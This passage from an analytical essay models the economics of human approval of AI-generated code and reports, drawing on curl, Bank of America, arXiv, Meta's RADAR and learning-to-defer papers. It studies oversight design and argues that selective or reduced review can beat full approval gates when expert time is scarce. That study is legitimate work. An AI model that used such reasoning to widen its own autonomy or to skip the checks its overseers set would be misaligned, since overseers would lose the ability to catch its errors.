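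Stenberg was also working longer hours than before, and his wife had raised concerns about it. Nobody counts those extra hours, so they have no wage cost, though they are clearly a burden on him. A team that works longer hours like this will look less short of time than it is, until somebody burns out.

The load kept growing. In May the maintainers had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 for the release of 14 October. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 that year.

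Yet the project's other work continued. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from November, Stenberg says that curl merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn, about 200 of them bug fixes. Many of those fixes may have come from the security reports, but the volume suggests that the team as a whole was still some way from spending all its time on reviews.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one included a proposed change that would have created the reported flaw.

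Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 94% confirmed as real. But the AI was usually mistaken about how much the problem mattered, so the number of valid findings in a queue is a poor guide to the value of reviewing them.

### Reviews of ordinary code changes

The example team's situation is closer to approving routine AI-written changes, and counts of security reports don't show how much time engineers spend on that. Bartolucci and Vivo describe a software team whose AI assistant speeds up coding while review queues lengthen and senior engineers spend more time correcting code that had looked fine. They cite research finding that AI speeds up individual work and adds to the load on later stages, but their own paper presents a model and doesn't measure how long reviews take.

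curl offers a small piece of evidence against a general flood. Stenberg's October slides show the surge in vulnerability reports but not in ordinary bug reports or in pull requests, which are the code changes that people submit for approval. One possible reason is that finding a security flaw can bring a researcher credit, while a routine change to someone else's project brings less. A company that pays its engineers to produce changes with AI tools gives them a much stronger reason to fill the queue.

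### A thousand contractors

Bank of America dealt with its shortage by buying more hours. It brought in roughly 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). They joined about 3,000 technical staff who were already fixing flaws found by AI models. Much of that work is repair, which goes beyond approval but requires similar skills.

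The bank's reported spending is not a reliable basis for an hourly price for security work, because it also covers improvements to the bank's controls against money laundering, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, puts the combined figure at more than $200 million and adds that the bank didn't break it down. If each person works 520 hours in a quarter, $200 million comes to $385 an hour for the contractors alone, or $96 an hour for all 4,000 people. Either figure would be too high for the security work because it includes the spending on money laundering controls.

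The hiring shows that the bank thought the extra hours were worth at least what it paid for them. A rich company could find 1,000 people within months, while curl, which depends on support contracts and volunteers, could not afford more developers.

According to CBINEWS, the bank's chief executive expects the costs to fall and doesn't expect to need the contractors in the long run. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. But they also cite a news story in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, so the chief executive may be right. If AI output falls, the price goes back down the same steps. A company that expects a short peak may therefore do better with contractors than with permanent staff, even at a much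 higher rate.

### Why a longer queue doesn't give a price

None of these cases includes a measured shadow price. A queue that keeps growing while experts work at full capacity is good evidence that their time is scarce, but pricing that time also requires knowing what one more hour of review would achieve.

In the example, the team leaves 1,840 items a week unapproved at a multiple of 9 and 3,520 at a multiple of 16. The price is $600 in both cases.

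The price can fall even as the queue grows. Suppose the experts can't tell the three types of change apart until they have reviewed them. At the starting volume of 240 items a week, an average review is worth $293 an hour, so the experts review everything and spend the remaining 40 hours on their own work, and the price is $250. Now suppose the tools produce ten times as many cosmetic changes and no more of anything else, which raises the volume to 1,320 items a week. The average review is then worth only $152 an hour because most of the time goes to cosmetic changes, so the experts do all their own work first and the price falls to $152.

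This could well describe part of what happened to curl, where most of the claims in November's batch were minor. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts describe a more serious report, which arrived on 15 September during the project's busiest autumn. It concerned a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, although they were already so overloaded that they had refused all reports in July. Since they handled the most serious report first, an extra hour of their time would probably have gone to one of the minor ones.

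## Using the price to decide what gets reviewed

curl's maintainers could see at once which report to handle first. Routine AI output is harder to sort, and a team that can't check all of it needs a rule. An expert should review an output when the expected benefit exceeds the hours the review takes multiplied by the shadow price:

p × d × L > h × λ

Here p is the probability that the output contains an error, d is the chance that review catches it, L is what the company saves by catching it, h is the length of the review in hours, and λ is the shadow price.

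Suppose an error costs $2,000 and a half-hour review always catches it. At the $100 hourly wage, the review costs $50, so it is worth doing when the probability of an error is above 2.5%. The threshold rises to 6.25% at $250 an hour and 15% at $600. If review caught only four errors in five, the threshold at $600 would be 18.75%. When experts have time to spare and the price is zero, any output that might contain an error is worth reviewing.

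Whether to review a change depends on the expected loss, so even an unlikely error can justify a review. A change with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss has an expected loss of $1,000, so it's worth a half-hour review, which costs $300 at $600 an hour.

### More output, more unchecked errors

A higher price lets more errors through. Estimating how many requires recalculating the price, because the $250 and $600 figures came from a team with an approval gate. If unreviewed changes go live anyway, a review is worth only the losses it prevents.

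Suppose the example team's tools produce 240 changes a week, and an error in any of them costs $2,000. Forty changes have a 10% chance of an error, 100 have a 4% chance and 100 have a 1% chance. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing the three groups is worth $400, $160 and $40 an hour. The experts still have 160 hours, and they have 80 hours of their own work to do, worth $250 an hour.

| Volume multiple | Price of an expert hour | Error probability at which review breaks even | Errors produced per week | Errors that go live |
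|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 1% | 9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | $160 | 4% | 18 | 6.8 |
| 6 | $250 | 6.25% | 54 | 30 |
| 10 | $400 | 10% | 90 | 58 |

When output grows tenfold, the share of errors that the experts catch falls from about nine in ten to just over one in three, so the number of errors that reach customers grows more than seventyfold.

The rule still makes the best use of the 160 hours. At a multiple of 10, the experts can review 320 of the 2,400 changes. They would catch 12 errors a week by picking changes at random, but they catch 32 by picking the riskiest. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much a team can check when software does part of the checking, but the formula doesn't determine which outputs to check. If software handles 20% and the experts have half the hours they need for the rest, the checked share is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%.

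The price also affects how long a review should last. In their queueing model, Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of a missed error falls exponentially with review time. If review could eventually find every error, the best time to stop is after

(1/κ) × ln(κ × L × p / λ)

hours, where κ measures the reviewer's skill. Take a change with a 20% chance of a $2,000 error, and a reviewer with a κ of 4, who catches 86% of errors in half an hour. The review should last 42 minutes at $100 an hour, 28 minutes at $250 and 15 minutes at $600. The chance that an error remains afterwards is 1.3%, 3.1% and 7.5%.

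### When nothing may pass unreviewed

When every output needs approval before release, a higher price for review means fewer approved outputs. It adds errors only if busy reviewers start to rush.

The price of review can be used to decide which outputs are worth producing. At $250 an hour, a half-hour review costs $125, so a cosmetic change worth $60 isn't worth requesting, even if an AI tool makes it for free. People need to know the price before they request changes, or they will fill the queue with work that no expert will approve.

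The cost of an approved change includes the time spent reviewing changes that fail. If each review takes half an hour and a third of changes fail, each approved change uses an average of 45 minutes of expert time, which costs $187.50 at $250 an hour. A request can become worthwhile if the tool makes its output easier to check. At $600 an hour, a half-hour review costs $300, which is too much for a feature worth $200, but a 15-minute review costs only $150.

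### Software that chooses when to ask an expert

When review is optional, software can apply the rule. For each case, a learning-to-defer system either uses the AI's answer or passes the case to an expert.

The simplest systems use a known fee. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, describe systems that ask an expert when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee for asking. They add that an inaccurate expert can be worth paying. If a forecaster always predicts temperatures that are too high, the system can learn to subtract the error. But someone has to set the fee, and a company that sets it at the expert's wage will ask too often when experts are scarce.

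A system can instead work out the price from a limit on how often it may ask an expert. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) let the software consult an expert on no more than a fixed share of cases. They prove that the best policy is to ask only when the expected gain exceeds a cutoff (the price), and that the cutoff is the lowest one that keeps within the limit. Suppose the software handles 1,000 cases and may consult an expert on 100 of them. It should rank the cases by expected gain and ask about the top 100, so the cutoff is about the expected gain from the hundredth case. If an expert would help with only 60 cases, the software can ask about all of them without reaching the limit, and the cutoff is zero.

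That cutoff is a shadow price in different units. If an error costs $2,000, a review takes half an hour, and the cutoff is a 6.25-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an error, then an expert hour is worth $250.

Pugnana and colleagues also show that the value of asking the expert depends on how the software uses the reply. In one of their examples, the AI has one of two facts about a case and the expert has the other. Each alone is right half the time, and choosing between their answers does no better, but combining the two facts gives the right answer every time.

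### Putting a price on the queue

A limit on the average share of cases does not account for waiting. A hundred questions spread over a month are easier for an expert to handle than a hundred that all arrive on a Monday morning.

Social media companies face this problem on a large scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer a month. Platforms typically remove posts with a high harm score, keep those with a low one and send the rest to a reviewer. Fixed cut-offs ignore how uncertain the score is, and they send too many posts to reviewers in a busy week and too few in a quiet one.

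Lykouris and Weng's method first compares the expected losses from keeping and removing a post. Suppose a post has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case keeping it would lose 10 units a day, and a 70% chance of being harmless, in which case removing it would lose 2 units a day. Keeping it loses 3 units a day on average and removing it loses 1.4, so without a reviewer the software should remove it. If people would have viewed the post for five days, removing it loses 7 units on average. The software sends the post to a reviewer if that loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1, it does so when fewer than seven are waiting.

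Unlike the length of most queues, the length of this one can give a price because the rule controls which posts join it. As the queue grows, the rule excludes the less valuable posts, so the length settles near the value of the least valuable post still worth reviewing.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of a longer queue directly. In their system, a language model answers each question 20 times. The software takes the most common answer, uses the level of agreement as a confidence score, and then either accepts the answer or adds the question to an expert's queue.

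Adding a question has a marginal cost of deferral with two parts. One is the fee for the review. The other is the expected increase in future costs from a longer backlog, both because questions wait longer and because the next risky question becomes more expensive to send. The question should go to the expert when

c × (1 − a) > M(b)

where c is the cost of a wrong answer, a is the model's accuracy at that level of confidence, and M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral with b questions already waiting. The fee resembles the wage cost, and the cost of the backlog resembles the scarcity premium.

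Saketos and colleagues' main experiments use relative costs. If a wrong answer costs $2,000, their review fee is $500, and each waiting question costs $60 a round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. The calculation is simplest in the last round, when no more questions will arrive:

- With nobody waiting, the new question adds an expected $111 in waiting costs. The total is $611, so review pays if the answer has more than a 31% chance of being wrong.
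- With seven questions waiting, it adds $1,311. The total is $1,811, and review pays only above 91%.

The tests used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two main models, over 100,000 questions. Each figure is the extra loss, measured in wrong answers, compared with a policy that is given the model's true accuracy from the start.

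| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns accuracy cautiously and counts the queue | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Learns from simple averages and counts the queue | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Trusts the confidence score and counts the queue | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy cautiously but ignores the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Ignoring the queue hardly matters on the school problems, because the model gets about 95% of them right and rarely needs the expert. On the other two sets, it is the most expensive mistake, because software that counts only the expert's fee keeps sending questions to an expert who can't keep up.

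In other tests by Saketos and colleagues, on artificial data, accuracy fell as the price of review rose. When review was free, the software sent 49% of questions to the expert, and 90% of final answers were right. With a fee of half the cost of an error, it sent 19%, and 80% of final answers were right. When the fee exceeded the cost of an error, it sent none, and accuracy fell to 68%, the model's accuracy on its own.

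No people took part in any of these tests. The simulated expert is always right, so the results overstate the benefit of expert review. The tests also used small language models, although the rule doesn't depend on the model.

### Quotas and fees

An organisation can also limit how much work each person sends to reviewers. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced such a limit on 1 October 2026. Its volunteer moderators check whether submissions meet its standards. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), describes the limit as a stopgap. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets.

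Each person may now submit at most two papers a month to arXiv. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) noted, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

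Submissions rose anyway, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been even higher without the limit, which may also have changed who submitted. But the day after the limit began, the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out an obvious gap in it, that large collaborations can have different co-authors take turns to submit.

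As long as arXiv's moderators check every paper, their time limits the total under any rule, and without a quota the excess papers wait. Avasthi's (2026) objection that arXiv has fitted the scientific record to its volunteers' time would therefore apply without the quota too. A better objection is that the quota doesn't account for quality. It lets a researcher submit two thin papers in a month but blocks a third, however good it is. The quota works like a price only for people with more than two papers, who have a reason to send their best.

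A company with a quota for each team has the same problem. Suppose reviewers can handle 40 changes, one team has 40 worth $200 each, and another has 40 worth $60 each. A quota of 20 per team produces $5,200 of value. If the company instead charges a team's budget $125 per review, only the first team sends its changes, which produces $8,000. The company could get the same result by letting the second team sell its 20 places to the first. But a quota can limit the load even when nobody knows the right price, whereas the queue grows if a fee is too low.

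Fees suit arXiv less well than they suit a company. If moderating a paper took ten minutes and an hour of a moderator's time were worth $60, the fee would be $10. A rich laboratory wouldn't notice that, but it might deter a student in a poor country who had written a better paper. A refundable deposit would be fairer. If arXiv took a $50 deposit and returned it on acceptance, an author with a 90% chance of acceptance would expect to lose $5, and one with a 20% chance would expect to lose $40.

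arXiv already has a penalty that works a little like this. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. But arXiv requires unmistakable evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist, so an author who submits a thin but accurate paper risks nothing.

SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, used a blunter limit. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months starting in November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones.

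### When the sums are wrong

A price helps only if the values compared with it are accurate, and the people who supply those values often want a review. Suppose the team that requests cosmetic changes reports that each is worth $130, when it is really worth $60. Under the example company's approval gate, the changes then appear to bring in $260 per hour of review and move ahead of the experts' own work. At the starting volume, reviewing them takes 40 hours a week from that work, so each week the company loses $10,000 worth of the experts' own work and gains $4,800 from the changes.

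Charging the team's budget for each review discourages this, because the team would be paying $125 for something worth $60. It works less well in December, when a manager has unspent money that expires at the end of the year. The company can also check a sample of past claims against what the changes earned.

Wrong error probabilities are harder to notice. When all 20 of the model's answers to a medical question agreed in Saketos and colleagues' tests, the shared answer was right only 79% of the time. At $600 an hour, software that treated agreement as certainty would skip the review. If an error costs $2,000, each skipped review would save $300 of expert time at an expected cost of $420.

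The software may never detect such a mistake, because it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. In the same tests, software that relied on simple averages would stop sending the expert questions at some level of confidence after a few lucky correct answers, so later errors at that level went undetected. In 100 runs with one small model on the competition problems, the extra cost ranged from 11 wrong answers to 10,658. The cautious version avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far.

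A company can protect itself by having experts review a small random sample of the outputs that the rule would let through. Lykouris and Weng similarly send some posts to reviewers mainly to improve the software's later decisions, but never keep more than one such post in the queue. Learning can also take less expert time. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) used less than 40% of the usual number of expert queries to train systems to choose among several experts, with no loss of accuracy.

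High prices make the problem worse. When Saketos and colleagues raised the cost of waiting a hundredfold, completed reviews fell from about 25,000 to 11,000 out of 50,000 questions. A team that is very short of reviewers therefore learns less about which outputs are safe to skip. It should keep reviewing its random sample even when each review looks too expensive.

The calculation can also leave out costs to people outside the company. Suppose an error costs the company $2,000 and its customers another $18,000, and a half-hour review costs $125 at $250 an hour. Counting only the company's costs, the review is worth doing when the chance of an error is above 6.25%, but that threshold falls to 0.625% when customers' costs are included. If a change has a 5% chance of an error, skipping the review saves the company $125 and creates an expected loss of $1,000, of which customers bear $900.

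Counting customers' losses changes the price as well as the threshold. When the team that reviews selectively has twice its starting volume and counts only its own losses, an expert hour is worth $160 and 6.8 errors go live each week. If it also counts its customers' losses, every review becomes more valuable than the experts' own work. The experts give up that work, the price rises to $400, and the number of errors that go live falls to 1.6 a week.

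## Comparing an approval-gated design with a more autonomous one

The shadow price shows whether one more review is worth an expert's time. Removing the approval gate is a bigger decision, because it frees all the review hours at once and releases every output in the queue.

The cost of a gate is its forgone output, which the company can calculate as the best total value the team could produce without the gate minus the best total with it. Multiplying the hours that experts spend on reviews by the price of an hour gives the wrong total, whether the company uses the wage or the shadow price.

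If the example team removes its gate at the starting volume, all 240 changes go live as soon as the AI tools make them, and the experts spend their 80 hours on their own work. The week is worth $55,200, compared with $50,400 under the gate, so the forgone output is $4,800. The table repeats the calculation at higher volumes.

| Volume multiple | Review hours worked | Those hours at the wage | Those hours at the shadow price | Best total without the gate | Best total with the gate | Forgone output |
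|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | $8,000 | $9,600 | $55,200 | $50,400 | $4,800 |
| 2 | 120 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $90,400 | $66,000 | $24,400 |
| 3 | 160 | $16,000 | $64,000 | $125,600 | $76,000 | $49,600 |
| 10 | 160 | $16,000 | $96,000 | $372,000 | $96,000 | $276,000 |

These figures assume that the company pays the same five experts with or without the gate, and that an unreviewed change is worth as much as an approved one before counting the harm from errors. The second assumption fails if approval itself adds value, as when a client pays more for a report that an engineer has signed. The forgone output would then be lower.

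At the starting volume, the wage figure overstates the gate's cost because the reviews displace no other work. The experts already finish their own work and would be idle for 80 hours a week without the gate. The only cost is the value of the 80 cosmetic changes the gate leaves unapproved. At twice that volume, the gate displaces 40 hours of the team's own work, worth $10,000, and leaves 240 cosmetic changes unapproved, worth $14,400, so the wage figure is only half the true cost.

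At a multiple of 10, the experts give up all their own work, but that work is worth only $20,000. The other $256,000 comes from 2,080 changes that nobody reviews, including 800 features and 80 repairs. A calculation based on review hours can't include these changes, because nobody spends time reviewing them.

The shadow price gives the right total if the company applies it to the hours the team lacks. At a multiple of 2, the team has 320 hours of work and 160 hours to do it in. The first 40 extra hours would be worth $250 each and the next 120 worth $120 each, for a total of $24,400. The $30,000 in the table is wrong because it comes from charging $250 for each of the 120 hours the team already spends on review. At a multiple of 10, the team lacks 1,120 hours, so charging for only the 160 it works makes the total far too low.

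### How the wrong figure changes the decision

Suppose that at a multiple of 2 the gate prevents $18,000 of losses a week. The gate costs $24,400, so the company loses $6,400 a week on it, though it would look worthwhile if judged by the $12,000 wage figure. At the starting volume, a gate that prevents $6,000 of losses costs $4,800 and leaves the company $1,200 better off, even though its $8,000 wage bill is more than the losses it prevents.

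The gate prevents losses from changes that never go live as well as from errors caught in review. If review catches every error, gating all changes is worthwhile when the average change would otherwise cause more than $20 of losses at the starting volume, $51 at twice that volume, or $115 at ten times. The average change is worth about $147, so at high volumes, where the gate mostly keeps changes from going live, it is worthwhile only if AI output does nearly as much harm as good.

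The comparison also depends on the payroll assumption. If the company would lay off half the experts after removing the gate, it would save $8,000 a week at the starting volume. The gate would then cost $12,800 a week, and the $6,000 of losses it prevents would not justify it.

Published formulas often use a fixed cost per review. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up a fixed cost for each decision an AI agent makes alone, a higher fixed cost for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error. At $50 per half-hour review, the example team's 2,400 changes at a multiple of 10 would cost $120,000 to review. That figure would be correct if the company could hire and dismiss experts freely at $100 an hour. But the present staff has time for only 320 reviews, so it could not do all the work the figure covers.

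### Gating only some outputs

A company can also review only some changes. Suppose that, at a multiple of 2, it keeps the gate for repairs (type A) and lets features and cosmetic changes go live at once. The 80 repairs take 40 hours to review and the experts' own work takes 80, so the team needs 120 of its 160 hours. Pricing the review hours at the experts' wage would give $4,000, but since review displaces no other work, the gate is worth having if it prevents any losses at all.

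Extending the gate to features (type B) would add 80 hours of review and displace 40 hours of the experts' own work, at a cost of $10,000. Extending it to cosmetic changes as well would cost another $14,400. So the $24,400 cost of the full gate comes entirely from the two less valuable types.

Suppose repairs account for $11,000 of the $18,000 in losses, features for $4,000 and cosmetic changes for $3,000. Gating only the repairs leaves the company $11,000 a week better off than having no gate, while gating everything leaves it $6,400 worse off. The team can also use its 40 spare hours to review half the features, which prevents another $2,000 of losses.

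The gate on repairs costs nothing until the volume multiple passes 4. At a multiple of 10, repairs alone need 200 hours, and the forgone output is worth $44,000, compared with $276,000 for the full gate.

Selective gating depends on knowing which changes are risky before anybody reads them. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested models for this at Amazon Prime Video, which usually blocked all changes during live events. The best model flagged 83% of the risky changes on average across two datasets. The complexity of the code's structure was a much better sign of risk than the number of lines added or deleted, which was unreliable. If the example company used a model that good, about one in six risky changes would still go live unreviewed.

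*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar policy at an unnamed large technology company. The company used to stop all code changes during the holiday season, which lowered risk but made developers less productive. It has since moved towards managing changes according to their risk.

### A selective gate at Meta

The largest reported test of selective gating is at Meta, where AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the share that somebody reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes go live without human review.

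RADAR first excludes sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting rules. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause a serious failure, and a language model checks the code for signs of risk. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. Meta also excludes any automated tool for fixing code in bulk if its changes caused a failure in the previous 60 days.

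Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause failures. At a multiple of 2, the example team would review 48 changes a week, which would take 24 hours. If all errors cost the same and reviewers caught every error in the flagged changes, this gate would prevent $10,800 of losses without forgoing any output.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and serious failures were a fiftieth as common. Meanwhile, Meta had relaxed the main risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%.

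Those rates mostly show that RADAR is good at picking safe changes. They don't show what human review would have added, because the changes RADAR picks would probably have failed less often under human review too. Meta could measure the difference by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the failure rates. Without such a test, the savings in reviewers' time are clearer than the effect on safety.

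### What economic theory says about autonomy

Ide and Talamàs (2025) prove in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that an economy produces strictly more with autonomous AI than with non-autonomous AI. In their model, "non-autonomous" doesn't mean "needs approval", so the result doesn't necessarily count against approval gates.

In the model, people and AI agents try to solve problems of varying difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem may ask a more knowledgeable person or AI agent, and answering takes time. An autonomous AI agent can work on problems or give advice, while a non-autonomous one can only give advice. Computing power is plentiful but the number of people to advise is limited, so when AI can only give advice, some computing power sits idle and output is lower than with autonomous AI.

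Under an approval gate, AI does the work and a person checks it. The nearest arrangement in the model, which counts as autonomous, is a firm where AI agents do the routine work and a human expert helps only with the problems they can't solve. Suppose an AI agent solves 80% of its problems, and each request for help takes the expert half as long as the agent spends on a problem. One expert can then support ten agents. If the expert has to check every result, and checking takes as long as helping, one expert can support only two. If the agents improve and solve 95% of their problems, an expert who helps only with failures can support 40 agents, while one who checks every result can still support only two.

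The theorem therefore doesn't measure the loss from a gate, though a gate can waste capacity in a similar way. While 2,080 of the example team's 2,400 changes wait in a queue, the computing power that produced them has been no more useful than if it had sat idle.

In the model, an AI agent that fails to solve a problem produces nothing but does no damage. The result, like the forgone-output column in the table, therefore measures output before any losses from errors. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add mistakes that look like correct answers and the time people need to check and correct them. They find that as AI improves, firms at first need more experts per worker and only later need fewer. They warn that a company that cuts its senior staff too early could create a bottleneck in quality control.

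Ide and Talamàs also find that the most knowledgeable workers do better with autonomous AI, which handles routine work for them, while the least knowledgeable do better with AI that only advises, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. A government might accept lower output to reduce inequality, but the model doesn't estimate how much output it would give up.

### Does human review improve the output?

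An approval gate is worthwhile only if reviewers improve the results, and the evidence that they do is weaker for strong AI models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a relevant online trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, recruited mostly through an online research platform. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks came from the participants' own professions, such as revising a financial report, and took 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and participants could double their $15 pay by scoring 5 or more.

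For written and analytical tasks, Merali also had the AI models do the work alone. People working without AI received an average grade of 3.52, and people working with AI averaged 4.34. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But the grades of people working with AI stayed at around 4.35, whichever model they used. People improved on the work of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but people using the strongest models scored well below what those models achieved alone.

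Merali concludes that people lower the quality of strong output towards their own level. However, participants were working with a chatbot, not approving finished work. Some may have asked for only part of the answer or given poor instructions, so they may never have seen the draft that scored 6. A reviewer who can only approve a draft or send it back can't make it worse by rewriting it, although rejecting a good draft also has a downside. The trial is better evidence about how people use chatbots than about approval gates.

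The ceiling didn't appear in a trial with 300 professional translators either. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that translators with stronger models translated better as well as faster.

A fact-checking experiment is closer to an approval gate, because participants saw the AI's assessment of a finished statement and then made the final decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, while an AI model gave the probability that each was true. In a second stage, they compared ways of dividing the decisions between people and software. People who decided every case with the AI's help were right 72.3% of the time. When software decided the cases where the AI was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9%.

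People did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was most uncertain. The participants were members of the public, and Agarwal and colleagues note that an earlier study found a different bias in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight.

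The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a revision from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used the same data on people's behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Share of cases decided by people |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the AI's assessment | 83.0% | 100% |
| AI alone | 86.4% | 0% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 86.7% | 13.9% |

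With a model this good, letting people decide everything makes the results worse. Selective review still helps slightly. For every 1,000 statements, people would make 139 decisions and add three or four correct answers. Participants averaged 47 seconds per decision, so each extra correct answer would take about half an hour of human time. At $250 an hour, selective review is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about $125. Even this small gain is uncertain, because Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

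A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, cited in the doctors' magazine Medical Economics, found that pairing people with AI improved results when people were better at the task and worsened them when AI was better.

The order of work can also matter. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either alone, but only when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. An approval gate also puts the AI first and the human second, so this study is some evidence in its favour.

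None of these studies measures how well a senior engineer checks changes to a familiar system. Such an engineer may have knowledge the AI lacks, such as which old program will break if a file moves. A company can find out what its own reviewers add by putting known errors into the review queue and counting how many they catch.

### Two responses to a high price

The company can't tell from the high price of expert time alone whether to let AI act with less supervision or invest in more. The high price makes supervision expensive, but it also means an extra hour of it is worth a lot. At a multiple of 2, an expert hour is worth $250 under the full gate, and the company has several ways to respond. The table compares each design with having no gate, using the same $18,000 of losses as before.

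| Design at a volume multiple of 2 | Losses prevented per week | Forgone output or extra pay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Gate on everything | $18,000 | $24,400 | −$6,400 |
| Gate on everything, with five more experts | $18,000 | $16,000 | $2,000 |
| Gate on everything, with 15-minute reviews | $18,000 | $9,600 | $8,400 |
| Gate on repairs | $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 |
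| Gate on repairs and half the features | $13,000 | $0 | $13,000 |

Hiring experts makes the full gate worthwhile if they are available at $100 an hour. Speeding up reviews helps more if the faster reviews catch as many errors, though this excludes the cost of the tools. But the best design in the table gates fewer changes and needs no extra spending.

The approval gate causes much of the scarcity of expert time. Under the last design, an extra expert hour would go to reviewing two more features, which would prevent only $50 of losses. The price of an hour therefore falls from $250 to $50, half the wage, and hiring more experts is no longer worthwhile. A company should check whether its own approval rule is making reviewers' time expensive before it hires more of them.

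Faster review tools are also worth more to a company that gates everything than to one that gates selectively. Halving review times is worth $14,800 a week to a company that gates everything. A company that already gates selectively could use the faster tools to review all the repairs and features and a third of the cosmetic changes, which would prevent $16,000 of losses, only $3,000 more than it prevents without them.

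Tools may also need to help reviewers notice errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when they checked an AI agent's work from a long list of its steps. Speeding up that kind of review would save time without helping people catch those errors. Asking for approval less often may help more, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when requests come too often or leave too little time.

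*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing less important AI agents or adding reviewers. At a multiple of 2, the example team could switch off the tool that makes cosmetic changes and lose nothing, because under the full gate nobody has time to review them. This would shorten the queue but would not recover the $14,400 that those changes could have been worth.

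Removing the gate makes more sense when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, when the AI is already better than its reviewers, or when no more reviewers are available and the company can't tell risky outputs from safe ones. Some checking is still needed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone must decide beforehand what an agent may do, keep enough evidence to spot trouble, and repair any damage afterwards.

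Without a gate, the example team would have 80 idle hours a week for this work. But suppose that at a multiple of 10, one change in 20 needs an hour of repair. The repairs would take 120 hours a week, so the experts would give up 40 hours of their own work, worth $10,000. The company should count that $10,000 among the losses that a gate would prevent.

### Harm to people outside the company

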